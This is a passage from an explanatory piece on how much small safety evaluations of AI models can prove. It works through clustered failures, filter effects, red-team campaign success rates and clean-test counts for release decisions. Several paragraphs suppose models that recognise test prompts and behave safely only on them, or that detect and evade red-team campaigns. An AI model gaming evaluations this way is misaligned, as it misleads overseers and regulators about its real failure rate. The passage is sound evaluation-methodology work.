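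Failures also tend to occur in clusters. Suppose a test has 300 prompts made from 12 templates, and a model either passes or fails every prompt from a template. Passing all 300 prompts then amounts to passing only 12 independent tests, and the 95 percent upper limit on the share of templates that the model fails is 22 percent, compared with a 1 percent limit on the failure rate if all 300 prompts were independent.

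Safeguards can cause clustering too. If a filter blocks all the prompts in a test, the clean result mostly measures the filter. An attacker who finds a way around it may get a very different failure rate. Changing the filter can also make the old score matrix useless.

If a model can detect tests, its results can be misleading even when the test prompts are selected at random. Suppose a model would fail 1 percent of requests in ordinary use, but recognises 90 percent of test prompts and behaves safely on those. Its measured failure rate is then 0.1 percent, so it has a 74 percent chance of passing 300 tests, compared with 5 percent if it recognised none. If it recognises every test, more tests of the same kind provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

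Expert attempts to provoke failures can be more informative than a fixed list of prompts, but Kaur argues that the evaluator needs to know how well those attempts work. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If dangerous models detect and evade 80 percent of campaigns, the success rate against them drops to 18 percent, and a failed campaign lowers the odds by only 9 percent. Testing the campaign on a model known to be dangerous helps measure its success rate, but that model may be worse than the target model at detecting tests.

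### What a small evaluation can support in a release decision

A few hundred random tests can support a claim that a failure is uncommon under stated conditions, including the type of request, the safeguards and the number of attempts. A short structured test can check whether common behaviours have changed in a new version, and an unexpected result is a good reason to run the full benchmark. One confirmed dangerous result can justify delaying a release, because it proves the model is capable of the behaviour, even if the rate is unknown.

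The strength of evidence needed from a clean result depends on how bad a mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be at an unacceptable level or at half that level, which would be acceptable. The regulator also considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Approving the release then takes 915 clean tests if the unacceptable rate is 1 percent, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01 percent.

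No structured estimator can make up that difference from earlier models' scores alone, because those scores may contain no example of the failure. A small test also can't show that a model will resist attackers who adapt to its defences, or that it behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. For harms too rare to test at a feasible scale, Kaur recommends that developers say so openly and name the other evidence they rely on.
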